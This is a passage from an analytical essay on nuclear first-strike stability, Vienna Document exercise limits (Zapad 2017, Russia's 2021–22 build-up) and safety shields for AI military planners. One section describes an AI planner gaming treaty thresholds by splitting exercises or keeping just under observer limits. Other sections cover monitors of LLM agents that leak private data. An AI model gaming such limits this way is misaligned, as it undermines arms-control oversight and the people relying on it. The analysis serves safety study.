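Chinese and Russian analysts don't seem to have settled the question either. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* reports that they see the system as a threat to their countries' ability to retaliate, but also doubt that it will work.

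### Three nuclear powers

Adding more countries can reverse the result on defences. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, calculated the incentives of all the major nuclear powers to strike first, in every possible coalition. Small and medium defences for the United States and Russia raised the incentive for those two countries but lowered it for the others, and the overall incentive fell.

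Recent papers argue about three nuclear powers, but none seems to include a new calculation of the index. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) uses a model from 1990 to estimate how many space-based interceptors the United States would need and what they would cost. Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), argue that the overall size of each country's force now matters more than its exact composition. They are asking who would back down in a crisis, while RAND asked who would gain by attacking, so their claim does not necessarily contradict RAND's apparently opposite finding.

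The nearest thing to an updated calculation is a simpler test from 2023. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, imagines three identical nuclear powers, one of which attacks another. The victim must be able to retaliate against both rivals while still holding back enough warheads to destroy the vulnerable weapons of the one that has not attacked. In symbols, the condition is:

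*s* − (1 − *s*) ÷ *c* ≥ *u*

Here *s* is the share of each force that can survive an attack, *c* is the number of vulnerable warheads that one attacking warhead can destroy, and *u* is the share of the force needed for retaliation. If *u* is one third and *c* is 2, at least 56% of each force must be able to survive an attack. If every vulnerable missile carries one warhead and sits in a silo that takes two warheads to destroy, *c* is 0.5 and the requirement rises to nearly 80%.

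Miles therefore thinks the United States should welcome Russian and Chinese moves to put several warheads on each silo-based missile, since it would then need fewer of its own warheads to target them. Analysts usually see such missiles as destabilising, because one attacking warhead can destroy many. Canavan's model supports that view, and stability in it generally rises as the number of warheads per missile falls. The models give different results because Canavan's countries have only vulnerable missiles, whereas those in Miles's model have enough submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate even if their silos are destroyed.

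Even the survivable share is hard to determine. Miles puts it at about 70% for the United States, leaving out bombers and counting every missile submarine as safe. If only half of the submarines are at sea, it drops below 40%. If the analyst leaves out the submarines in port, it rises back above 50%. (Submarines in port are also very easy to destroy, which raises *c* and lowers the requirement.) A planner with a rule based on this test could pass or fail the same fleet depending on how the analyst counted the submarines in port.

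### Fear, fatalism and Davis's models

Leaders who think they are about to lose their country are unlikely to compare index values such as 0.845 and 0.910. Paul Davis, a colleague of Kent's at RAND, thought analysts paid too much attention to forces and too little to the people who would decide whether to strike. For *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he first wrote short stories that each led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, then checked them against research on how people make mistakes and sorted the lines of reasoning that had led to an attack.

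In some stories leaders attacked to gain an advantage, which is roughly what the index measures. In most they acted out of desperation or fatalism. They believed that total war was inevitable and imminent, that the enemy would almost certainly strike if they did not, or that striking second would be far worse than striking first. Davis called these "dangerous ideas" and found good psychological reasons why leaders might hold them even when they were false. People tend to ignore unlikely outcomes, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and assume that an opponent is purely malicious. Under stress they may also plan for the worst case or gamble on the best one, where an analyst would use the average.

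Uncertainty about losses could change the result in the example of Blue and Red. With D and A in place, Red's expected loss from waiting is 32 (0.40 × 80), well below its threshold of 60. But suppose Red's staff can estimate only that the loss from a Blue attack would be between 80 and 160, and its leaders use the higher figure. The expected loss is then 64, which is above the threshold, so the posture is no longer safe.

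Davis proposed building computer models that use explicit rules to simulate how a leader might reason. Analysts could change the leader's assumptions and see what conclusions follow. Davis accepted that nobody can test such models against real nuclear first strikes. The models are useful for exposing chains of reasoning that a damage calculation leaves out, and perhaps for helping staffs prepare information that would correct a dangerous idea during a crisis. For example, leaders might need reminding that striking first would not save their country either.

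This partly answers the objection about fear. It gives a reviewer better questions to ask about a planner's recommendations, such as whether three steps in one week would make a Blue attack look certain. But it doesn't provide a cut-off, and two reviewers could run the same model with different assumptions and reach opposite answers. The index is still useful. Davis points out that dangerous ideas are sometimes correct, because whoever strikes first does gain an advantage when forces are badly exposed. Calculations like Kent's can help identify those cases.

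### When the verdict depends on an estimate

Kent normally used the index to compare sets of forces, not to decide whether any particular one was stable. A state constraint requires that decision, so someone has to choose a cut-off and supply the numbers. *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (Chrzanowski, 1991), a talk by an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists some of the assumptions behind such numbers, including how many forces are on alert, whether missiles would launch promptly after an attack, and which targets a retaliation must cover. Chrzanowski thought the calculations were more useful for exposing these issues than for their conclusions.

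Blue's planner has the same problem. With dispersal, alert and forward deployment (F) all in place, Red's expected loss was 66 from waiting and 60 from striking first (L1), so Red would lose less by striking first. If the bombers that dispersal protects raise L1 to 75, Red would lose less by waiting, and the full posture becomes stable.

Blue has changed only its estimate of how much Red thinks the surviving bombers could do, not the three steps. An analyst who expects Red's satellites to find most of the dispersed aircraft might put L1 at 64, which makes the posture unstable again. People already disagree about whether satellites could find mobile missile launchers after they disperse. pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that satellites and AI image analysis could find most of them, though defenders could build countermeasures. Even with L1 at 75, the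 posture becomes unstable if Blue has underestimated *p* by 0.08.

Even if everyone accepted 75, the planner could not assume that dispersal always moves Red further from its threshold for striking. On a quiet day it does, because the gap between L1 and the expected loss from waiting grows from 56 (60 minus 4) to 59 (75 minus 16). If A and F are already in place, dispersal cuts that gap from 12 (60 minus 48) to 9 (75 minus 66). The posture is still stable, but Red is closer to striking than it was before Blue dispersed its bombers. Dispersal would have to raise L1 above 78 to widen the gap in that case.

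## The Vienna Document's limits on military exercises

RAND's first-strike stability index depends on estimates that careful analysts can disagree about. European governments have used cruder limits based on the number of troops and tanks.

The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and nearly every other European country. Governments adopted the first version in 1990 and the current one in 2011. The OSCE traces it to a Cold War fear that one alliance would gather an army for an exercise and then use it for a surprise attack. Sending one regiment to a training ground is harmless, so the Document's limits apply to the total forces in an exercise.

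### What the Document counts

*The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a paper for the Russian research institute PIR Center, lists the main thresholds. A state must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise that reaches any figure in the first column below, and must invite foreign observers if the exercise reaches any figure in the second.

| | Notice | Observers |
| --- | --- | --- |
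| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

Landings from the sea or the air require observers if they involve at least 3,500 troops. The rules apply in Europe as far east as the Urals, and in Central Asia.

These levels only oblige a state to disclose its exercises, but Chapter VIII of the Document limits how many large ones it may hold. A state may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in three calendar years. It may hold at most six a year with more than 13,000 troops, and only three of those may exceed 25,000.

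The Vienna Document has an exemption for "snap" exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops. The state has to report such an exercise only when it starts, and it need not invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours. Some exemption is reasonable, because an army can't test its readiness if everyone knows the date six weeks ahead. But the exemption depends on what the troops knew, so it applies even if the general staff has been planning the exercise for months. Russia's chief of the general staff counted 24 large snap exercises by November 2017, according to NATO (2017), and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops.

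### Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus held the exercise Zapad ("West") from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared 12,700 troops (10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia), 250 tanks, 430 armoured combat vehicles and 200 artillery pieces. Every total was below the level that requires observers, the troop total by 300. Belarus notified the other OSCE states of the exercise on 2 August, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus*. That was 43 days before it began, one day more than the Document requires.

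NATO accused Russia of dividing its large exercises into parts that were each too small to require observers. Its evidence includes a list of Russia's annual strategic exercises, here sorted by whether NATO considers the military district to be covered by the Document:

| Exercise | Covered? | Declared troops | Estimated troops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kavkaz 2008 | Yes | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Yes | 11,900 | 13,000 |
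| Kavkaz 2012 | Yes | 8,000 | No estimate |
| Zapad 2013 | Yes | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Yes | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Yes | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |
| Vostok 2010 | No | 20,000 | No estimate |
| Tsentr 2011 | No | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | No | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | No | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |

The estimates vary in reliability. For example, the 40,000 for 2008 seems to be the force that entered Georgia a few days after the exercise ended. The declared figures are better evidence because they are Russia's own. Russia declared fewer than 13,000 troops for all six exercises in the covered districts, but well over 13,000 for three of the four elsewhere. Ten exercises are not many, but it is hard to see why Russia would train on a much smaller scale opposite NATO than in Siberia.

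Outside estimates of the number of troops in Zapad 2017 varied widely. General Ben Hodges, who commanded US ground forces in Europe, guessed that there were more than 40,000, according to Digital Journal. Before the exercise, Poland had expected about 100,000, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) argued that Western commentators had fixated on 100,000 and that the real number was almost certainly lower.

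Igor Sutyagin's *Zapad-2017*, written for RUSI just before the exercise, gave the most detailed count. He matched the declared equipment to actual units. The tanks, vehicles and guns declared for the Russian side corresponded to two regiments and a reconnaissance battalion, which have about 4,700 soldiers rather than the declared 2,500. That correction alone raised the openly declared part of the exercise to 14,900 troops, above the observation level. Russia had also requested 4,162 railway carriages to move equipment to Belarus, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016, and he concluded that a whole tank division was going there. Adding about 41,000 troops from formations that Russia had not announced, he expected 65,000 to 70,000 in all.

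NATO's later estimate of the total was almost the same, but it put only about 12,000 troops in Belarus, too few to include the tank division Sutyagin counted there. So even a careful outside count can get the total about right and the locations wrong. NATO's figure also means that the Belarusian part was probably below 13,000, as declared, so NATO's charge depends on adding the troops in Russia.

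Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, objected that NATO was counting all military activity in Russia as part of Zapad (Nordwall 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*). He also pointed out that critics had announced their figures before the exercise began (Interfax, *Allegations of Russia's understating Zapad 2017 parameters "baseless"*). But Grushko had made a similar calculation in July, when he added up about thirty NATO drills planned for June to November and got more than 40,000 troops, according to TASS.

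NATO's sum is fairer than his, because it covered one week and his covered six months. NATO also quotes the head of the Russian army, General Salyukov, as saying afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise", which is good evidence that the parts belonged together. Shakirov's narrower defence is that both snap checks and exercises just below the threshold comply with Russia's formal commitments, though he suggests that Russia could hold one fully observed exercise as a gesture.

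### When separate exercises count as one

A rule that adds exercises together has to define what makes them one exercise. The Document counts land forces that take part in the same activity under "a single operational command". A fuller definition could also cover when, where and why the troops exercise.

Governments can rearrange commands on paper. In December 2014, Russia made its Northern Fleet a separate joint command, which then held its own intensive exercises during Zapad 2017. According to War on the Rocks, Russia regularly holds simultaneous exercises nearby under supposedly separate commands. A rule could instead count everything under the same general staff, but that would include the entire army.

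Dates are also flexible. According to War on the Rocks, Russian troops typically start moving well before the declared dates and continue well after them. If a rule added up all exercises held within 30 days of each other, a state could space them 31 days apart. It could also send soldiers home and leave their tanks behind. Counting all troops and equipment present on any given day, including equipment without crews, would mostly close these loopholes.

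A planner can avoid a rule that adds up all forces within 300 kilometres by keeping some units at 310. How quickly the units could join up matters more than their distance, and Sutyagin's railway carriages are a rough measure of that.

An exercise's purpose would often be the most revealing test. DFRLab's *#ZapadWatch* (2017) noted that in August 2017 the Interfax news agency called a separate exercise, with about 50 ships and support vessels, "a preparatory stage" of Zapad. But if such statements had legal consequences, press offices would stop making them. Russia officially described Zapad as an anti-terrorist exercise, although it involved three days of armoured operations with air support to defeat the "terrorists".

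If a rule counts drills as one exercise only when they are linked by time, place, command and purpose, a state can escape it by breaking any one of those links. If one link is enough, the rule will combine many unrelated drills. Relying on time and place alone would probably work better, because outsiders can check both from satellite images and rail traffic, while a government writes its own account of command and purpose. This would sometimes combine two drills that really were separate, which matters little if the consequence is a visit from observers but more if it is a ban.

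### The build-up around Ukraine

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. Ukraine invoked Chapter III of the Document, which lets any worried state demand an explanation of "unusual" military activity. Chapter III sets no troop level, so a state can't avoid it by splitting up its force. The state conducting the activity has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for consultations and then a meeting of all the OSCE states.

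Ian Davis (not the RAND analyst) describes what happened next in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia reportedly stayed away from the April meeting, but in May it let Swiss inspectors visit two regions near the border. It withdrew only some of its troops, and in November it began building up its forces again. In January 2022 it refused a Latvian inspection, reportedly citing Covid-19.

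Russia was also about to hold an exercise in Belarus. According to *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*, by the British diplomat Ankur Narayan, Russia assured the other states on 26 January that the troops and weapons involved did not exceed the notification threshold. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania got the same answer when they asked Belarus for details on 9 February. Belarus attended the resulting meeting, but the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) said that attending did not mean it accepted the use of Chapter III. Belarus and Ukraine also agreed to let each other observe their exercises.

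Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. Russia replied eight hours after the deadline and did not address the substance of the request, according to the UK Government's *Foreign Secretary statement on Russia's failure to turn up*. In *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*, Maria Zakharova said Russia was doing nothing "unusual" near Ukraine and so had nothing to discuss, and that the unusual activity was Ukraine's. Representatives of 44 states attended the consultations, but Russia did not.

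Russia was again absent from the last meeting, on 18 February, six days before it attacked Ukraine. At the meeting, Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea (OSCE, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum*, 2022). These figures are roughly ten times the observation level for troops and six times the level for tanks. Ukraine also complained that Russia had ignored the recommendations of April 2021.

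Davis concludes that the Document helped draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. Russia's refusals may also have been informative, since a state with an innocent exercise loses little by explaining it. But Russia had also refused to attend in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, so its absence was not a reliable warning.

There was an earlier example in March 2014, when Ukraine invited military observers under the same chapter and unidentified armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. Shakirov quotes the analyst Johan Engvall, who called the Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis.

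### How states use the Document now

The 2011 text is still current, although the OSCE states are supposed to reissue the Document every five years. In October 2017, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called for a lower observation threshold and for rapid observation of snap exercises (NATO). Russia refused to update the Document separately from wider questions, including NATO's policy towards Russia. After the second failure to reissue it, a statement in the OSCE's security forum blamed Russia in particular.

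A lower threshold would have made splitting an exercise harder to disguise, but it would not have solved the problem. A state that wants to exercise 65,000 troops without observers has to split them into at least six parts when the threshold is 13,000. If negotiators halved the threshold to 6,500, the state would need at least eleven.

Some states still carry out the Document's routine work. An instruction the US Air Force (2025) issued in November covers the annual exchange of information, exercise calendars and inspections. In February 2026 Narayan asked at the OSCE forum what Russia would do to make large military activities more transparent. Britain was still waiting for answers to its questions about airspace incidents in 2025. It is unclear how much information Russia still provides.

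### An AI planner near a threshold

The legal bans on AI launch decisions would not have stopped a planner from recommending the troop movements of 2021 and 2022. The Vienna Document's totals covered those movements, or would have if Russia had counted honestly. Honest counting should be easier for a planner that adds up its own recommendations, because it has the full list of orders. But a planner that looks for the plan requiring the least time or the fewest resources creates a different problem.

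If a commander wants 12,000 troops to train near a border as soon as possible, a single exercise requires 42 days' notice, but two exercises of 6,000 under separate commands require none. An AI planner set to minimise delay would choose the split, and one set to minimise cost might recommend 12,900 troops instead of 13,000 to avoid hosting observers. Both could do so without being told to evade the rule or having any concept of evasion. This is an inference from how optimisation works, and no published study seems to have tested it on a military planner.

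A developer could test whether the threshold is determining a planner's recommendations by moving it while keeping training needs the same. The threshold is determining them if the planner recommends exercises of 12,900 troops under a limit of 13,000 and 10,900 under a limit of 11,000. NATO's list of Russian exercises includes a similar comparison, between districts where the threshold applies and districts where it does not.

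The same thing can happen with a limit on Red's incentive to strike. With Blue's missiles on alert and its strike forces forward, Red's expected loss from waiting is 48. Dispersing all of Blue's bombers would raise it to 66, past Red's threshold of 60, but if the effect is proportional, dispersing 65% of them would raise it to only 59.7. A planner that maximizes the number of bombers off their bases will therefore recommend dispersing about 65%, which complies with the limit but leaves almost no margin. Red would lose 120 in a Blue attack, so its expected loss rises by 1.2 for each percentage point it adds to its estimate of the probability of an attack. Red would reach its threshold if it thought an attack 0.25 percentage points more likely than Blue had estimated.

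Blue could instead set the planner's limit at 50, which leaves a margin of 10 in Red's expected loss. Blue could then underestimate the probability by about 8 percentage points (10 ÷ 1.2) before Red had reason to strike. But the planner would disperse only about a ninth of the bombers and leave the rest on their bases, exposed to the attack that Blue fears.

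## Filters that keep a planner inside a safe set

Setting the planner's limit at 50 instead of 60 protects Blue against errors in its estimates. It protects less against events that change Blue's posture after the planner makes its recommendation. For example, with Blue's bombers dispersed (D) and its strike forces forward (F), Red's expected loss from waiting is 42, which satisfies even the stricter limit. If a warning then puts Blue's missiles on alert (A), that loss rises to 66 and Red has reason to strike.

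Control engineers handle such problems by computing the safe set (in the bank-account example, balances of £400 or more). They then put a filter after the planner to block any step that would leave the set.

### Working backwards from the forbidden posture

The computation starts with every situation that is not forbidden and then deletes situations in repeated passes:

S₀ = all situations that are not forbidden

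Sₖ₊₁ = every situation *x* in Sₖ for which some step *u* keeps next(*x*, *u*, *e*) in Sₖ for every event *e*

The expression next(*x*, *u*, *e*) stands for the situation that follows *x* if the planner takes step *u* and outside event *e* happens. Doing nothing counts as a step, and "nothing happens" counts as an event. Each pass deletes every situation from which some event leads out of the current set whatever step the planner takes. Deleting a situation can make others that lead to it unsafe, so the computer repeats the pass until nothing changes. The remaining situations form the safe set.

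Suppose a warning may trigger standing orders that put Blue's missiles on alert before the planner's next step, much as a change of DEFCON triggered other orders in 1962. Suppose also that Blue cannot bring any force back before that step. Only the posture with all three steps is forbidden, so S₀ contains the other seven postures.

The first pass deletes D with F. If the planner does nothing there, a warning adds A and completes the forbidden posture. The planner's only other option is to add A itself, which has the same result. The other six postures remain because the planner can safely do nothing in them, since a warning leads at worst to A, to D with A, or to A with F. The second pass deletes nothing, so the safe set contains six of the eight postures. A rule that only banned entering the forbidden posture would also have allowed D with F.

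### What the filter blocks

The filter lets a step through if every event that might follow it leaves Blue in the safe set. From each safe posture, it treats the remaining steps as follows:

| Current posture | Allowed | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | D, A, F | – |
| D | A | F |
| A | D, F | – |
| F | A | D |
| D and A | – | F |
| A and F | – | D |

Blue can disperse its bombers or send its strike forces forward, but it must reverse one step before taking the other. If a planner sends forces forward in a quiet month because nothing forbids it, it can't disperse the bombers until it has pulled those forces back. The commander who approves F ought to know about this restriction.

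The computation can produce a very simple rule, such as "Never D and F together." A duty officer could apply it without a computer, and an auditor could check a list of orders against it.

Computer scientists call this kind of filter a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced it into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and may try something disastrous. They treat safety as a game between the program and its environment, and the safe set is the set of positions from which the program can always win. In one example, a car is heading for a cliff. A rule against driving over the edge is useless if it takes effect at the edge, so the shield has to slow the car well before then.

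Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in each second. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The danger comes from a commitment that the controller can't reverse quickly enough. A tank at 94 litres is fine in itself, as D and F are on a quiet day.

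A shield can list the safe steps before the planner chooses, or check the planner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Neither version depends on how the planner works, so a staff could run one as separate software around a language model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, warn that when several AI agents share a task, a constraint can get lost in a summary or a handover. They want software to check each critical action against a current, signed record of the constraints rather than an agent's memory of them. For Blue, that record would have to include the moves of all three commands.

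### A frightened Red

Suppose something outside Blue's control has frightened Red, so that Red's estimate of the probability of a Blue attack, *p*, is 0.20 higher in every posture. Three postures are now forbidden: D with F (66), A with F (72), and all three steps (90). F alone (48) is below the threshold of 60, but a warning would turn it into A with F, which is forbidden, so the first pass deletes F. The safe set shrinks to four postures: no steps, D, A, and D with A.

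This causes a problem if Blue's strike forces are already forward and take a week to withdraw. Blue has left the safe set since yesterday without doing anything. If Blue's missiles are also on alert, Red already has reason to strike. If they aren't, Blue can withdraw safely only if no warning arrives during that week.

Blue could avoid this by treating Red's fright as one more outside event. The computer then has 16 situations to consider, the eight postures with a calm Red and the same eight with a frightened Red. Twelve are not forbidden. If at most one event happens at a time, the first pass deletes three of these: D with F and A with F while Red is calm, and F alone while Red is frightened. The first pass keeps F alone with a calm Red, because no single event leads from it directly to a forbidden situation. The second pass deletes it, because it leads to situations that the first pass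 deleted.

Eight of the 16 remain, and none of them includes F. If Red could become alarmed at any time, and forward forces take a week to withdraw, Blue's planner may never recommend sending them. Many commanders would find that unacceptable, but they could shorten the withdrawal or change the standing orders on alerts, and either change might allow F again. They can at least see from the calculation which of their own arrangements makes the deployment dangerous.

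### Measuring the margin

Shielding sorts situations into safe and unsafe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a related method from control engineering, also measures how safe each situation is. It suits quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. The method grew out of the mathematics of pursuit, which Rufus Isaacs set out in a 1965 book with applications to warfare.

The method starts with a function ℓ(*x*), which measures how far a situation is from the forbidden ones and is zero or negative inside them. It then works backwards in time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use this equation, here in the notation of the safe-set formula:

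V(*x*) = the smaller of ℓ(*x*) and [max over *u*, min over *e*, of V(next(*x*, *u*, *e*))]

V is the smallest margin the system will have between now and the end of the period if the planner always takes its best step and events always turn out as badly as possible. At the end of the period, V equals ℓ. The safe situations are those where V is above zero.

For Blue, ℓ can be 60 minus Red's expected loss from waiting. With a calm Red and the possibility of a warning, the margins are:

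| Posture | Margin now (ℓ) | Worst margin (V) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 | 40 |
| D | 44 | 28 |
| A | 40 | 40 |
| F | 36 | 12 |
| D and A | 28 | 28 |
| D and F | 18 | −6 |
| A and F | 12 | 12 |
| D, A and F | −6 | −6 |

Dispersing the bombers and alerting the missiles has a better worst margin than sending forces forward (28 against 12), although its margin today is smaller (28 against 36). The worst margins differ because a warning can still make the forward deployment more alarming, while the missiles in the other posture are already on alert.

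### How large a problem a computer can solve

The usual complaint about these methods is that the number of situations grows too fast. Blue's three steps give only eight postures, but 30 steps would give more than a billion. The computing time for a shield grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the model doubles with every extra step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), reports that the best current methods can handle billions of situations, but that real applications may need far more. An exact shield for Blue could therefore cover about 30 yes-or-no steps if the model includes nothing about Red.

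Safe sets are harder to compute when the quantities are continuous. The standard method divides each quantity into a grid, and until recently a computer took minutes to hours to solve a single case. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports solving a pursuit problem with three variables 112 times a second on one graphics card, and one with four variables 61 times a second. A robot can thus recompute its safe set as the wind changes instead of relying on one computed before the mission. But the four-variable grid has 31 values per variable, or about 920,000 cells, and each further variable multiplies that by 31. At the same speed per cell, ten variables would take more than five months. Blue can wait longer than a robot, since its posture changes over hours or days, but a description of two countries' forces would need many more than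 ten variables.

Neural networks can handle more variables because they approximate V without filling in a whole grid. The network that Feng and colleagues trained handled a problem with 80 variables and wrongly labelled about 2% of the unsafe situations as safe. They could check this because the problem splits into simple parts with a known solution. In a harder test, where a drone with 13 variables had to fly through a gate, the network classed 3.73% of all situations as safe, and a statistical check certified nearly all of those, 3.65% of the total. The same check certified nothing for the two older learning methods.

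The method also works on real hardware. A small car with the filter completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, while the same car without the filter crashed three times on the first lap. But the certificate for the drone allows a failure rate of up to 1%, which is far too high if a failure means nuclear war. The engineers could also simulate their vehicles 100,000 times using physics they understand, whereas Blue has no comparable simulator of Red.

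Another way to handle a large problem is to divide it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) computes the danger from each adversary separately and then combines the results, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds protection for a group of agents from smaller pieces. If Blue gave each command a separate shield, the shields would miss the combined danger, just as the three commanders did. Blue would have to keep interacting steps together when dividing the problem, and someone would have to know beforehand which steps interact.

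### Learning from the record: SafetyDrift

All of these methods need a model of what each step leads to. If nobody can write one down, it may be possible to learn one from experience. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried this with office software agents. An agent might read customer records, save them to a working file and then email a summary to the team. Each step is normal, but if the email contains the raw records, the agent has leaked private data.

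Claude Sonnet carried out 40 tasks in a simulated office, several times each, for a total of 357 runs. After every step, the researchers recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. Fixed rules turned these three facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read passwords is at "elevated", and it reaches "violated" if it also makes an irreversible network request.

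From 285 of the runs, they estimated how often agents moved from each level to every other level. An agent at "mild", for example, had a 13% chance of moving to "violated" at its next step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps. After each step, a monitor looks up this chance, using separate figures for each of four types of task, and intervenes if the chance is too high.

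On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught only 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. When it was shown the three latest steps, it caught two more violations (22) but also wrongly flagged three more safe runs (16).

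The risk of a violation also depended heavily on the task. An agent at "mild" had an 85% chance of committing one within five steps in communication tasks, but the chance stayed below 5% from every level in system administration and code debugging.

Much of the monitor's advantage may come from distinguishing types of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 others. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor. The violation count is probably also too high, because the rules could not detect whether an agent had removed private details before sending an email.

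Still, SafetyDrift shows how to forecast a combined violation without first listing every dangerous combination. Its predictions improved little after about 200 runs, a manageable number. A military version would need a few hundred crises in which it is known whether the opponent struck, and the historical record contains almost none. Simulated crises could fill the gap, but the forecast would then depend on how a simulated opponent behaves.

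Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested filters in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. In office tasks, all four agents kept to the safety rules better when the filter could block actions, by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. When the forecast was only advice, two of the four did worse than with no forecast. This is some evidence for using filters that can block actions rather than warnings that a planner may ignore.

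But blocking reduced task completion for three of the four agents and required about six times as much text processing. In household tasks, it increased the share of confirmed safe successes for only one agent. Longer-range forecasts also tended to miss more of the risky steps, which is a serious weakness if danger builds up over a week.

In one check, they reversed the content of the predictions, and one agent's safety score rose from 85 to 90 while its task completion fell from 82 to 14. A filter that stops nearly everything will look very safe in a test that counts only violations. Blue should therefore also test whether its filter lets through the steps it ought to allow.

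### When nobody can observe the opponent's beliefs

A car's filter can measure the distance to the cliff, but Blue's filter needs *p*, which exists only in the minds of Red's leaders. Careful analysts already disagree about stability estimates that leave *p* out. Könighofer and colleagues accept that hidden information makes exact computation very hard and sometimes impossible, so they propose allowing only steps that are safe whatever the hidden information turns out to be.

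Blue can do this by setting an upper limit on how far it may have underestimated *p*. The safe set then depends on that limit:

| Possible underestimate of *p* | Safe postures |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.10 | None, D, A, F, D and A, A and F |
| More than 0.10, up to 0.35 | None, D, A, D and A |
| More than 0.35, up to 0.50 | None, A |
| More than 0.50 | No posture is safe |

Blue doesn't need to know *p* exactly, since any limit between 0.10 and 0.35 gives the same four postures. Whether Red's fear is 0.15 or 0.30 higher than Blue thought makes no difference to what the planner may do. Near 0.10 or 0.35, a small change in the estimate can change which postures are allowed, so Blue should focus its intelligence effort there.

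Information about Blue's own forces can also arrive late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) deals with filters that receive observations only after a delay. If reports from the bomber bases take six hours to arrive, the filter has to account for every order the bases might have carried out in that time.

### A safe set that leaves the bombers exposed

The third row of that table supports the strongest complaint commanders are likely to make, which is that the filter seems backwards. If Blue may have underestimated *p* by 0.40, the filter lets Blue put missiles on alert but not disperse its bombers, even though dispersal is the more defensive step. It does this because, under the standing order, a warning may raise the missiles to alert at any moment. The filter can therefore allow only postures that would be safe with the missiles on alert, and dispersed bombers with alerted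 missiles (D with A) is not a safe posture.

In the last row, Blue has no safe posture, even with its forces at rest. With an extra 0.52, for example, Red's expected loss from waiting is about 46 when Blue has taken no steps, but a warning would raise it to about 62. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists if there is no safe action, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

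Blue can also enlarge its safe set by changing its own standing orders, which take up much of the room within the limits set by Red's fear. If a warning no longer raised the missiles to alert automatically, then at an extra 0.40 the safe set would be no steps, D, and A, so Blue could disperse its bombers. At an extra 0.52, no steps and D would both be safe. However, the missiles would be more exposed if the warning were real.

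Blue should check whether the safe set is empty before it relies on the filter. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to prove in advance that a shield will always have a safe action available. Planning staffs could run the same kind of check on their standing orders every year, long before a crisis.

If events push Blue outside the set anyway, the filter needs a fallback, such as braking for a car or landing for a drone. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the theory of safety filters to language-model agents. It trains a second policy to replace an unsafe action with a safe one, because refusing to act may not prevent the harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shielding tool that falls back on the least risky action available.

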